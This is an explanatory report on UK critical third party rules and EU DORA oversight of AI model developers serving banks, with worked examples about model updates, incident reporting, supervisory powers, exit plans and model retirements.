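| Risk management | Identify, monitor and manage risks to the service | Plan for a shortage of processors or the loss of key engineers |
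| Supply chain | Manage risks from suppliers and take reasonable steps to make essential ones cooperate | Check the cloud company that runs the model |
| Technology and cyber resilience | Take reasonable steps to make the technology resilient, and test it regularly | Protect the model's weights from tampering |
| Change management | Assess, record, test, verify and approve each change before making it | Do this for new model versions, and for new filters or settings |
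| Mapping | Document the people, suppliers and technology behind the service, and how they depend on one another | List model versions, data centres and monitoring tools |
| Incident management | Set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and keep a playbook for incidents | Decide how long the model can be unavailable, and perhaps how far its accuracy can fall |
| Termination | Prepare for an orderly end to the service | Help banks to leave |

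The supply-chain requirement can also affect companies that the Treasury has not designated. Birch, the imaginary developer that sells only through a designated cloud company, could count as an essential supplier to that company's service. The cloud company would then have to take reasonable steps to make Birch cooperate and give the regulators relevant information. Birch would have no duties of its own under these rules, so the cloud company would have to rely largely on its contract with Birch.

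The regulators expect CTPs to show on request that they are financially viable, though CTPs do not have to hold capital as banks do. A young developer that relies on investors may find it harder to show viability than Microsoft does.

The guidance uses "must" for what the rules require and "should" for how the regulators expect a CTP to comply. For example, Alder must test a change before making it, and should plan how to respond if the change causes an incident, which may include reversing the change. A CTP can meet an expectation in more than one way, so the regime is stricter about results than about methods.

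### Deadlines and tests

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*. This gives the following timetable:

| Duty | Deadline | Date for the first four CTPs |
|---|---|---|
| Interim self-assessment | 3 months after designation takes effect | 13 October 2026 |
| Map of resources, incident playbook, first playbook exercise and first scenario tests | 12 months after designation takes effect | 13 July 2027 |
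| Annual self-assessment | Every year after the interim one | October 2027 |
| Next playbook exercise | Within two years of the first | July 2029 at the latest |

The rules only require scenario tests to be regular. The 12-month deadline comes from the guidance, and the regulators expect tests at least once a year.

In a scenario test, a CTP assumes that something has gone badly wrong and checks whether it could keep the service within its tolerable level of disruption. Suppose Alder runs its model in three data centres, each at 70% of capacity. If one fails, the other two would need to run at 105% of capacity (3 × 70% ÷ 2), so some requests would fail. If each centre normally ran at 60%, the remaining two would run at 90%, and the service could continue. The regulators expect CTPs to consider peak periods too, so Alder would need to do this calculation for the busiest shopping day of the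 year.

Scenarios must be severe but plausible, which the regulators interpret as consistent with past events or a reasonable extrapolation from them. After the US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026, Alder would find it hard to argue that a sudden withdrawal is implausible.

In a playbook exercise, the CTP rehearses how it would communicate with its customers and support them in an incident. Alder would have to include a representative sample of the banks that use its systemic service. The banks do not have to take part, although the regulators consider it in the banks' interest to do so.

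A CTP explains in its self-assessments how it has complied with each duty. The regulators want it to be frank about weaknesses and to avoid an "excessive 'good news culture'". Only the regulators receive the interim self-assessment, which helps them decide what to look at first. The banks receive a redacted copy of each annual self-assessment, along with test results and the level of disruption the CTP considers tolerable. A bank could use these to check a claim such as "highly reliable" before it relies on Alder for more work.

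### Incidents and how to report them

Under the UK rules, an event or series of linked events is a CTP operational incident if it seriously disrupts the delivery of a systemic service. It is also an incident if it affects the CTP's operations in a way that may seriously harm the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of firms' assets, such as their data. If an intruder got into the systems where Alder keeps banks' payment data, that could be an incident even if the model kept running normally.

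In the PRA's text, "disruption" covers not only an outage but also a fall in the quality of the service, or a service "not performing as intended as a whole or in part". The disruption must be serious, however. The Bank of England expects a CTP to treat any disruption beyond its own maximum tolerable level as serious, and to consider whether the event needs urgent action from senior staff.

An incident leads to reports in three stages, which go to both the regulators and the affected firms:

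1. **Initial report**, as soon as practicable. It describes what happened, when the CTP detected it, which services it affected and how long recovery should take. It gives the cause only if the CTP knows it. The regulators also receive the names of the affected firms.
2. **Intermediate report**, as soon as practicable after any significant change, such as finding the cause or resolving the incident.
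3. **Final report**, normally within 30 working days of the incident's resolution. It covers root causes, repairs and the chance that the incident will happen again.

The regulators decided against a fixed deadline for the initial report because incidents vary so much, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). They expect a CTP to put speed before detail.

The regulators first proposed that incident reporting include events that could have caused disruption but didn't. Several suppliers and firms objected that this would produce too many reports, and the regulators agreed. A critical third party (CTP) instead includes combined figures for these near-misses in its self-assessments. It should still warn the regulators if an event is highly likely to become an incident soon.

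If Anthropic had been a critical third party in June 2026 and Fable 5 had been a systemic service, the suspension would almost certainly have been a reportable incident. The company would have had to tell the UK regulators and the affected banks as soon as practicable.

### Recommendations in the EU

DORA has no similar rulebook for providers. Under Article 33, the lead overseer assesses whether each critical ICT third-party provider (CTPP) has sound arrangements for managing the risks it may pose to financial firms. The assessment covers the security, availability, continuity and quality of the provider's services, and its governance, testing and incident handling. The overseer sets out its objectives and main actions for each provider in an annual plan.

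The overseer can then make recommendations, for example on the quality and security processes that a provider uses to roll out updates (Article 35). The provider has 60 calendar days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it will not. If it does not reply or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer makes this public. National authorities can then put pressure on the provider through the banks that use it.

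The UK's binding rules are not necessarily more demanding. They require Alder to test changes "appropriately", and Alder could argue that its usual tests are appropriate. An EU overseer could recommend a particular test, such as running each new version on a set of past payments, but Alder could refuse and explain why. The UK duty is compulsory but general, whereas the EU recommendation can be specific but is easier to refuse. (The UK regulators can also order a CTP to take a specific step.)

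The EU and the UK also differ on who must report incidents to the authorities. DORA requires financial firms, rather than their providers, to report major ICT incidents. A firm must submit its initial report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. One respondent to the UK consultation wanted providers there to report only to their customers, as in the EU. The UK regulators refused because they wanted to hear about incidents directly and promptly.

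A large developer could come under both regimes. The FCA says the UK regulators and the ESAs have signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing information and coordinating their response to incidents.

### A model update that changes fraud screening overnight

Suppose Alder replaces its model with a new version one night, and the four banks together screen 10 million payments a day. About 2,000 of those are fraudulent, and the banks' staff can review 60,000 flagged payments a day. The new version could flag too few payments or too many.

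| | Old version | New version, too lenient | New version, too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments flagged per day | 50,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Frauds caught, out of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Flagged payments left unreviewed per day | 0 | 0 | 140,000 |

The model answers every request at its usual speed in all three cases, so Alder's uptime is 100%. With the strict version, banks would notice the problem by the next morning, as customers called about missing payments. With the lenient version, 600 more frauds would get through each day, and staff would have less work than usual. The banks might not notice until customers reported the fraud.

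Whether this was a change-management failure depends on what Alder did before the update. The rules require it to assess, test, verify and approve the change, and the regulators expect it to tell customers about the potential impact and to keep monitoring the service afterwards. If Alder tested the new version only on general knowledge and coding, that testing would be hard to call appropriate for a service whose main systemic use is fraud screening.

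A small test can be useful. If the old version catches 80% of frauds, its measured rate on 400 known past frauds would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so a fall to 50% would be unmistakable. Alder may not have the banks' payment records or know what instructions and thresholds they use, but it could give the banks early access to the new version so they could run the test themselves.

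Some of the responsibility would then move to the banks. The regulators do not expect a CTP to take on duties that clearly belong to its customers. If Alder gave a month's notice and kept the old version available, but a bank switched without testing, the bank would be mostly to blame.

Whether the update was a reportable incident depends on its effect, however careful Alder was. The lenient version catches far fewer frauds, which is a fall in quality on any ordinary reading. The strict version catches slightly more, so Alder could say that it works as intended. The banks would answer that they intended to stop fraud without holding up 140,000 legitimate payments a day. The rules do not specify whose intention counts, but the regulators want CTPs to interpret "disruption" in light of the regime's purpose of protecting the financial system, which favours the banks' view.

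Seriousness is harder to judge, because Alder sets its own maximum tolerable level of disruption. The Bank of England expects that level to include at least one measure of time, and other measures only "if appropriate". If Alder chose "no more than four hours without service", a bad update that left the service running would never exceed the limit, and Alder could more easily argue that it had nothing to report. If it chose "no more than four hours with fraud detection below 70%", the lenient version would exceed the limit after four hours. A tolerance based only on time is probably inadequate for a model, and the regulators could challenge it.

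| What happened | Change-management failure? | Reportable incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder skipped the tests, and the banks missed far more fraud for three days | Yes | Probably |
| Alder tested with the banks and warned them, but a rare fault still caused the same losses | Probably not | Probably |
| Alder skipped the tests, but noticed the problem and restored the old version within ten minutes | Yes | Probably not, though it should count as a near-miss |
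| Alder tested the new version and gave notice. It caught more fraud, with a few more flags than staff could easily review | No | Probably not |

The update could therefore be either, both or neither. Alder might also be the last to learn of the problem, because each bank would see a change in its own flags and could blame its own software or a change in criminals' behaviour. The UK's new reporting rules for financial firms should help from March 2027, because regulators could compare reports from several banks and notice that the banks all use Alder.

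Under DORA, an EU bank would instead have to decide whether a bad model update is an ICT-related incident, defined as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or the bank's services. A bad update can clearly harm the bank's services, but it may not compromise the security of any system if nobody has broken in and nothing has crashed.

### Whether resilience includes the quality of answers

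Before the UK rules were final, the FCA's *AI Update* (2024) described the proposed regime as broad enough to cover the systemic use of a common AI model, and gave data bias and model robustness as examples.

The final rules support this reading for robustness. If a model works well on ordinary payments but fails on an unusual pattern that appears at several banks, it is not performing as intended. The regulators also give an example in their guidance, warning that if several firms rely on the same AI model from a CTP and it stops operating as intended, the consequences could be widespread and might undermine financial stability. This example comes from an explanation of systemic risk, not from the rules on incidents, but its wording closely matches the definition of disruption.

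Bias fits the incident definition less well. Suppose Alder's model has always flagged payments to people with foreign surnames too often. The definition would probably not cover this unless the bias suddenly got worse, because there has been no event and no fall in quality since the banks first tested the model. Alder might still have to manage the bias as a risk, but only if it threatened the delivery of a systemic service. The FCA could more naturally deal with it through the banks' own duties to treat customers fairly.

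The definition of an incident also fits gradual decline poorly. Criminals change their methods, so an unchanged model may catch one percentage point less fraud each month, which the guidance calls "model drift". No single day's decline would be an incident. The definition would apply only if the months of decline counted as a series of linked events and their combined effect became serious. To notice the decline, someone would have to measure the model's accuracy throughout.

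That job is likely to fall mainly to the banks. According to Freshfields (2026), the FCA's July 2026 Mills Review on the future of AI in retail finance calls for a shift from checking models when firms deploy them towards live monitoring, partly because AI models may update continuously.

There is a reasonable argument for excluding answer quality from resilience requirements. Language models make some mistakes even when working normally, so if answer quality were included, regulators would have to decide how many mistakes are too many for each use. They would then be judging the model itself, which banks must already do before relying on it. Most of the regime's practical tools, such as recovery times and back-up sites, also suit outages better than wrong answers.

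But the UK rules list reduced quality separately from unavailability, so it is hard to read them as covering only lost service. The most defensible reading is that resilience covers a serious fall from a service's normal quality, but not whether that quality was good or fair enough to begin with.

### What the duties leave out

The rules mostly concern systemic services, so they largely do not cover Alder's research, its internal use of models, or the training of its next model, which no bank is using yet. The change-management requirement would apply once Alder prepared to use the new model in the banks' service, and would concern the resilience of that service.

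The boundary is somewhat blurred, because the regulators expect a CTP to include anything that could reasonably affect the resilience of a systemic service. A decision by Alder to take processors away from the banks' service to speed up a training run would be in scope because of its effect on the banks. So would an internal AI agent that maintained the servers that run the banks' model, for the same reason.

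The theft of Alder's weights would probably not, on its own, be a CTP operational incident, because the weights belong to Alder and a thief who copied them would not interrupt the service or necessarily touch any bank's data. Alder might still have to tell the regulators under its duty to be open, since they expect notice of anything that could seriously damage a CTP's reputation.

If Alder kept its most capable model for its own researchers and sold the banks an older one, the regulators would oversee the service built on the older model. They would have little reason under these rules to examine the newer model unless it could affect that service.

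## What supervisors can inspect and enforce

Suppose the EU and the UK have both designated Alder, and its latest model version has started to miss fraud at four large banks. Supervisors would want to know what changed and to make Alder act if it did nothing. The EU overseer could penalise Alder for withholding information. Only the UK regulators could order it to restore the old version, but they could not fine it.

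### EU powers

The EBA is lead overseer for all 19 providers on the first EU list, according to PwC Legal (2026). DORA assigns each provider to the authority whose firms hold the largest share of its customers' assets, which favours the EBA because banks have large balance sheets. The table lists the powers regulators could use if the EBA also oversaw Alder, from mildest to strongest. It follows the text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

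| Power | What it allows | If Alder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request (Article 37) | The EBA asks for information | No penalty, though any answer must not mislead |
| Formal request (Article 37) | The EBA requires contracts, operational documents, security audits, incident reports and details of subcontractors | Daily penalty |
| Investigation (Article 38) | The EBA examines and copies records and data, and summons Alder's representatives to explain them | Daily penalty |
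| Inspection (Article 39) | The EBA enters offices and operation centres, and can seal premises and records | Daily penalty, and a warning that banks may have to end their contracts |
| Recommendation (Articles 35 and 42) | The EBA recommends changes to security, quality, contract terms or subcontracting | No penalty, but publicity if Alder's explanation is inadequate |
| Suspension or termination (Article 42) | The banks' own supervisors order them to stop using the service | The order binds the banks, so Alder cannot refuse it |

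A joint examination team of staff from the ESAs and from the authorities that supervise Alder's customers assists the EBA. The EBA has three months after an investigation or inspection to adopt recommendations. Before the EBA issues them, Alder has 30 days to show how they would affect customers outside finance. This step could help a model developer. If the EBA wanted slower updates, for example, Alder could reply that its other customers need security fixes quickly.

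The daily penalty can be up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. The EBA has to wait at least 30 days after telling the provider what it must do before imposing the penalty. If Alder's turnover is €7.3 billion a year, or €20 million a day, the maximum is €200,000 a day. Over 182 days, that is €36.4 million, about 0.5% of a year's turnover. A company might pay that much to withhold a damaging document, but the EBA would normally have to publish the penalty, so Alder's customers would learn that it was withholding something.

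These penalties apply when a provider refuses a formal request, an investigation or an inspection, or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. Alder could therefore reject the recommendation without paying a penalty, as long as it reported that it had done nothing. RegTech Analyst describes the penalties as applying to each day of non-compliance, which is too broad.

### UK powers

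The UK regulators' powers come from a chapter that Parliament added to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* in 2023. The regulators can require Alder to hand over any information they reasonably need to oversee it. They can also require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom either they or Alder appoints. In their joint statement on overseeing CTPs, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA explain that such a report does not imply wrongdoing (Bank of England, 2024). If the regulators suspect a breach, they can appoint investigators, who can enter premises under a warrant.

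The power of direction is the most useful for dealing with a bad update. A regulator can direct a CTP to do or stop doing something if this seems necessary or expedient for the regulator's objectives. The direction can take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably considers that necessary. After consulting the other two regulators, the FCA could therefore direct Alder to restore the old version that night. Alder could challenge the direction before a tribunal.

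If the regulators give a direction to reduce a threat to the financial system, a CTP that follows it in good faith is immune from claims for damages. If Alder had promised the new version to another customer, that customer could not claim damages from Alder for restoring the old one.

If Alder broke a rule or ignored a direction, the regulators could publicly censure it, restrict its services to financial firms, or ban firms from using them. The chapter contains no power to fine a CTP. The FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) lists the same measures and no fines. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* page may give a different impression, because it links to a general enforcement policy with "financial penalties" in the title. The regulators could, however, fine a bank that defied a ban, because they can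 fine authorised firms for breaching a requirement of the Act.

The lack of fines matters most when customers cannot easily leave. If Alder were censured, it could lose a lot of business if banks had a good alternative, but much less if they depended on its model.

The regulators intend to use formal powers early if necessary, and the Bank of England warns critical third parties not to treat their dealings with regulators as a negotiation. EU overseers have to rely more on persuasion.

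### Oversight so far

Both regimes are too new to have much of an enforcement record. According to PwC Legal, the ESAs set up the EU's examination teams by the end of 2025 and drafted oversight plans for 2026. There is little public evidence yet of what the teams have found or recommended.

UK oversight began in July 2026. Each CTP will normally have an annual review, after which the regulators will write to it about the greatest risks and the action they want. Its senior decision-makers must reply with a plan. The first year is different because the regulators are still learning about each company, and they accept that its interim self-assessment may not show full compliance. HSF Kramer reports that the chair of the Treasury Committee has said the committee will now examine how the regulators implement the regime.

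The regulators could already use this work to learn about AI, because they can ask a CTP about a service that is not yet systemic but could become so if firms adopt it quickly. For instance, they could ask Amazon Web Services how many UK banks use Claude through its platform and how quickly that number is growing. The answer would help them judge whether to recommend Anthropic for designation.

### What supervisors would need from a model developer

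To investigate Alder's update, supervisors would need several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it would show | Does the law reach it? | Who could interpret it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Whether fraud detection fell when Alder changed the model, its filters or its settings | Yes, for the service that banks use | Existing technology examiners, with the banks' incident reports |
| Evaluation results | Whether Alder tested the change on work like the banks' | Yes for the banks' service, but doubtful for research models | AI specialists and fraud experts together |
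| Incident logs | How often the service fails, and why | Yes. DORA names incident reports, and the UK regulators may request data on near-misses | Existing examiners for outages, AI specialists for wrong answers |
| Capacity plans | Whether Alder has enough processors for a busy day or a failed data centre | Yes, as operational documents | Engineers who already examine cloud companies |
| Test access | How the model answers now | Probably, though DORA does not mention it expressly | AI specialists and statisticians |

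Test access has the least certain legal basis. EU investigators can examine "any other material" relevant to their work, and inspections cover all systems that contribute to the service, but it is unclear whether these powers let investigators send their own questions to the model. UK regulators could direct Alder to open a test account, since a direction can require almost anything.

Supervisors could also buy ordinary commercial access to the model and test it. But the banks' version may have different instructions, filters and thresholds, so the results could be misleading. Testing a copy of one bank's actual set-up would be better.

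A small test can show whether a new version is worse at catching fraud if the supervisor gives the old and new versions the same payments. Suppose it tries 500 known frauds. The new version misses 50 that the old one caught, and catches 10 that the old one missed. If neither version were better, those 60 differences would split roughly evenly, with a typical gap of about √60, or 8. The actual gap is 40, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The supervisor would have to keep the payments secret so that Alder could not tune its model to them.

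Supervisors would not need the model's weights for any of this. They would learn little from a copy about the service banks use that they could not learn from testing, and keeping one would create another place from which the weights could be stolen.

A yearly review could easily miss a bad update. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, argue that one-time validation and periodic reviews are inadequate for generative AI. They propose that regulators run their own software agents, which would take in anonymised data from many firms and look for problems across the sector. Such a system could detect that fraud detection had fallen at all four of Alder's banks on the same night. However, the design is untested, and the agents could themselves miss some problems. UK regulators could start more simply by adding a weekly fraud-detection figure to the service availability data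 they may already request regularly.

### When the developer is in the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the United States. If the ESAs designate a provider from outside the EU, it has 12 months to set up an EU subsidiary. If it does not, EU financial firms may no longer use it.

A subsidiary gives the EBA an office to visit and people to question, but Alder's engineers and test records might still be in California. The EBA can inspect premises there only if it cannot get what it needs within the EU. It must also meet four conditions in Article 36:

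- the EBA considers the inspection necessary
- the inspection directly relates to services for EU financial firms
- Alder consents
- the relevant American authority, after official notice, does not object.

Even with consent, the EBA could not seal records in California or summon Alder's representatives there, but it could interview people who agreed to talk. If it could not inspect at all, it would have to work from the information it had and take the gaps into account in its recommendations.

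It isn't clear which American authority would have to be notified about a model developer, because model developers have no financial supervisor of their own. The US government could also object to foreign officials examining a model whose use abroad it wants to control, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

The EBA might do better with a formal request for documents, backed by the daily penalty. Article 37 does not restrict where the provider keeps them. Alder could argue that Article 36's conditions still apply to documents held abroad, because that article also mentions information requests.

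The UK does not require a critical third party to have a local subsidiary. In November the Treasury directly designated two American companies, BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., which Wraight lists by their legal names. If it had designated only a British sales company, the regulators could still have demanded information from the parent and commissioned a skilled person's report on it. But they can give directions only to the designated company, so for an AI provider the Treasury would need to designate the company that controls the model. A British warrant also would not authorise entry to an office in California.

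The UK and EU authorities can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. The Bank of England says UK regulators may ask a CTP for what it has already given its EU overseer, or ask the overseer for it directly. That would save Alder work, but would not help if neither side had a given document.

### Secrets and scarce expertise

Neither DORA's article on information requests nor the UK chapter exempts trade secrets, so Alder would probably argue about who could see the material and how they would protect it. Its concern would be reasonable, because an EU examination team can include people from many authorities, and a log of ways around the model's safeguards would be valuable to criminals. Examiners could read the most sensitive material at Alder's offices and take away only their conclusions.

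Finding people who understand the material may be harder. DORA requires members of the examination teams to have expertise in technology and operational risk, but does not mention AI. An EU regulation reproduced by Springlex (2025) allows one examiner to cover several providers. The overseers can also consult independent experts chosen for their knowledge of financial stability, digital resilience or technology security. An AI specialist could qualify, but the pool is not guaranteed to include one.

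The UK regulators can bring in a skilled person with the right background, but many people who know how to evaluate frontier models work for developers or sell services to them, so the regulators would need to check for conflicts of interest. They could ease the shortage of independent specialists by using them only where needed, since existing examiners can interpret version histories, capacity plans and most outage logs.

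### Who pays

EU providers pay for their own oversight through fees, which must cover the overseer's necessary costs, including examination teams and independent experts, and be proportionate to the provider's turnover. The UK regulators also want to recover their costs from CTPs. They are consulting on the charging principles, tariff base, fee model and method of calculation, according to Financial News.

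The tariff base, the figure the regulators would use to calculate each company's fee, could matter a great deal to a model developer. Suppose oversight of Alder and one cloud company costs £10 million a year.

| | Alder | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | £10 billion | £50 billion |
| Income from systemic services | £50 million | £950 million |
| Fee based on total revenue | £1.7 million | £8.3 million |
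| Fee based on systemic income | £0.5 million | £9.5 million |

The regulators' request for data on income from systemic services suggests that they are at least considering basing fees on it. This would suit a developer that earns little from finance. But if Alder took up a third of the examiners' time because its technology was unfamiliar, the cloud company would be paying for much of the oversight of Alder. Charging for the hours spent would avoid this, but Alder could not then predict its bill.

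### What a bank can audit by contract

A supervisor may have some access to a developer even before the developer is designated. If an EU bank uses a technology service for a critical or important function, DORA requires the contract to give the bank "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The bank's supervisor and any auditor the bank appoints get the same rights. If a bank relied on Alder for payment screening, the bank's supervisor could therefore inspect Alder even if Alder had not been designated.

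These rights have limits. If an audit would affect other customers' rights, which is likely when many customers share one model, the bank and Alder can agree on another form of assurance, such as an independent auditor's report. If Alder refused to cooperate at all, the bank could sue or end the contract, but it could not impose daily penalties.

A bank's audit rights also depend on contracts, so a bank that buys Birch's model through a cloud company has only the access that the cloud company has negotiated. An overseer can ask about all the banks that use the model, but a bank's audit covers only its own service and would not show how many others had the same problem.

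RegTech Analyst warns that designated providers may resist their customers' audits by arguing that the ESAs already oversee them. A bank should not accept this argument, because DORA leaves the bank fully responsible for its own risks. But two hundred separate audits of the same model would duplicate much of the work. Banks could jointly appoint one auditor to do the common work, and each could then check its own set-up.

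### Ordering firms off a model

If Alder rejected a recommendation and the risk remained, bank supervisors such as the ECB could order banks to suspend their use of the model or end their contracts. This is a last resort under DORA. The EBA can take three months to adopt its recommendation, Alder has 60 days to answer, and a bank's supervisor then warns the bank that an order may follow within 60 days. If each step took its full time, about seven months would pass between the end of the investigation and the order. The supervisor must also give the bank enough time to leave Alder safely.

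A sudden order to stop using the faulty model could do more harm than the model itself. Alder's lenient version catches 1,000 of the 2,000 frauds the four banks face each day. Suppose their older software would catch only 600, and they need 90 days to install another developer's model, which would catch 1,600.

| Decision | Frauds missed per day, first 90 days | Frauds missed per day afterwards |
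|---|---|---|
| Keep Alder's faulty version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stop using it immediately | 1,400 | 400 |
| Keep it for 90 days while installing the replacement | 1,000 | 400 |

Stopping immediately would let through 36,000 more frauds over the first 90 days than keeping the faulty version (400 × 90). After that, it would prevent 600 more a day than the faulty version, so the banks would need another 60 days to make up the difference. Moving to the replacement first is better from the start.

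The answer could change if an attacker had tampered with the model. The attacker might be able to choose which payments got through, and 90 days would be far too long to allow that. The older software would then be safer, although it normally catches less fraud.

The AI Consortium has discussed a similar problem with kill switches, controls for shutting an AI system down quickly. Some members asked whether using one could also impede payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England minutes of February 2026. Before ordering a shutdown, supervisors would therefore have to know whether each of Alder's banks would hold payments back or let them through unchecked.

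UK law makes a ban especially difficult. The regulators may impose one only if they are satisfied that it will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. But the Treasury designated Alder because disruption to its services could pose such a threat, so an immediate ban on a systemic service would rarely be lawful unless the banks had a replacement ready. DORA is less strict. Supervisors must consider the risk to a bank's continuity but may still go ahead with a ban.

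Narrower measures avoid most of this problem because they would put pressure on Alder without cutting off every bank at once. The UK regulators could stop Alder from signing new financial customers, or allow it to serve existing ones only with the old version. EU supervisors can order a partial suspension, so they could stop the model's use in payment screening but still allow it for drafting documents.

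A full ban is most credible against a provider that banks can easily replace, but the authorities are least likely to designate such a provider. Alder would know this when deciding whether to follow a recommendation. The threat of a ban would be more credible if the banks had already shown that they could run their fraud screening without Alder.

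## Exit plans and replacing a model

A bank that can leave its model provider quickly is less vulnerable to an outage or a withdrawal of service. EU and UK rules already require exit plans. These plans work fairly well for moving data to another supplier, but replacing a model requires much more testing.

### What the rules require

Article 28 of DORA requires an exit plan for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. A bank must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its service to customers. It must identify alternatives, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must cover a decline in quality as well as a supplier's failure, so a bank that uses a model to detect fraud should plan for the possibility that the model stays online but starts to miss fraud.

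Article 29 of DORA requires a bank, before it signs a contract, to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank would end up with several important contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. The bank must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it can still choose a supplier that is hard to replace. Under Article 30, the contract must require the supplier to return the bank's data in an accessible format and, for critical or important functions, to keep providing the service for an "adequate" transition period, whose length DORA does not define.

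In the UK, the PRA's *SS2/21* covers material outsourcing by banks and insurers. It separates planned exits from stressed exits, which follow a supplier's failure or sudden withdrawal. A stressed exit is a last resort for disruption that a firm cannot manage in other ways. The firm may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or find another method, as long as its important services continue. The PRA expects firms to start planning before they sign a contract, and to define a successful exit by measurable criteria such as cost and time.

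A CTP has to help its customers leave. The PRA's *Critical Third Parties* rules require it to prepare for the termination of a systemic service for any reason, support an orderly transfer and return firms' assets. The FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8* has the same wording. Under the regulators' joint guidance (Bank of England, 2024), a CTP should also write termination plans, share them with its customers and give them reasonable support during the transition. It does not have to hand over intellectual property beyond what an orderly exit requires. If Alder were a CTP, it would have to return a bank's payment records, but the bank probably couldn't demand a copy of the model's weights.

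All of this assumes the provider can keep operating for a while. A transition period helps little if a government orders the provider to stop the same day, as happened to Anthropic in June.

### Why a model is harder to move than data

When a bank moves a database to another cloud, it can compare the copy with the original record by record. When it replaces a model, the old and new models rarely give identical answers, so the bank has to decide which differences matter. It also loses some of the work it did to make the old model useful.

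| What the bank has built | What happens when it changes model |
|---|---|
| Prompts, the written instructions for the model | The new model may interpret the same words differently, so staff have to revise and retest them |
| Fine-tuning, extra training on the bank's own examples | The bank keeps the examples but loses the trained version |
| Connections to payment records and other tools | The new model may need different formats and settings |
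| Validation, the evidence that the system works | Most of it applies only to the old model |
| Staff habits | Reviewers know the old model's typical mistakes and have to learn the new one's |

When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions built on it. From 6 January 2027, its remaining self-serve customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs. A bank with a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January and cannot train a successor in the same way.

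Developers can also remove settings that a bank's software uses. Many have let customers adjust a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. A bank might set it low to make decisions more consistent. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the latest version of its API rejects any request that includes this setting. Software that worked with an older Claude model could therefore stop working even if the bank stayed with Anthropic.

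A bank should also avoid leaving its prompts and tests with the provider. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026. Customers had almost six months to move their prompts and tests, but a bank in a stressed exit might have no time.

There is less evidence about staff habits. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to ChatGPT after some paying subscribers said they needed more time to move certain kinds of work (OpenAI, 2026). Those subscribers were individual users. A bank's staff might adapt faster with training, or more slowly if they had reviewed thousands of the old model's drafts.

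### Versions end on the developer's timetable

A bank that is happy with its provider still has to replace its model from time to time, because developers retire old versions. The table shows the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with a recent example of each. The Google entries come from Google Cloud's *Model versions* and *Vertex AI release notes*.

| Developer | Usual notice | Recent example |
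|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, and possibly only 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: notice on 14 October 2026, shutdown on 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud | Stable models usually have a retirement date from release, and new access ends a month before it | Gemini 2.5: in April 2026, Google changed the date to 16 October 2026 |

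OpenAI gave users of GPT-4.1 three months' notice of its retirement, half of what it promises in its policy for generally available models. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's list of retirements does not state whether either applied. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

A cloud platform can retire a model on a different timetable from the model's developer. Anthropic says that Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service set their own retirement dates. Microsoft's *Model retirements*, an undated page, promises at least 60 days' notice for generally available OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. A bank that buys through Azure could therefore get less warning than OpenAI's direct customers.

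DORA's transition period may not help when a provider retires a model version. If the contract describes the service as "access to Alder's models", Alder can argue that the service continues when one version ends. A bank that needs a particular version for longer should name it in the contract. Otherwise, the bank may be entitled to leave because of a material change, but would still have to find a replacement by the retirement date.

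Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 about fourteen months after the date in the model's name. If a bank has to test a successor roughly once a year, it can test a competitor's model on the same cases with little extra work, which is one benefit of frequent retirements.

### Replacing the model behind a payment-dispute assistant

Suppose a bank handles disputed card payments with an assistant that runs on Alder's model. The assistant reads the customer's message, looks up the payment and drafts a decision, which staff approve or correct. The bank wants to move to another developer's model. All numbers in this example are assumptions.

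| Step | Starting from nothing | With a fallback already prepared |
|---|---|---|
| List the prompts, settings, filters and tools that rely on the old model | 2 weeks | Done |
| Check the new supplier's security and sign a contract | 6 weeks, alongside the steps before and after | Done |
| Rewrite the prompts and reconnect the tools | 4 weeks | Done |
| Test on past disputes and at full load, fix problems and retest | 4 weeks | 3 days |
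| Run both models on live disputes, showing staff only the old model's drafts | 3 weeks | Skipped |
| Move 5% of disputes to the new model, then 25%, then all | 3 weeks | 4 days |
| **Total** | **16 weeks** | **1 week** |

Sixteen weeks is 112 days, so a bank that started when it received 60 days' notice would finish 52 days late. With the 92 days that GPT-4.1 customers received, it would still finish 20 days late. Moving to Alder's own successor model would be faster, because the bank could skip most of the supplier checks and keep most of its connections. Retirements therefore tend to keep banks with the same developer, even if a competitor's model would be better.

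In a stressed exit, the bank can't run the old and new models side by side because the old one is no longer available. It should therefore save the old model's answers to a set of test disputes in advance, so that it can compare them with the new model's.

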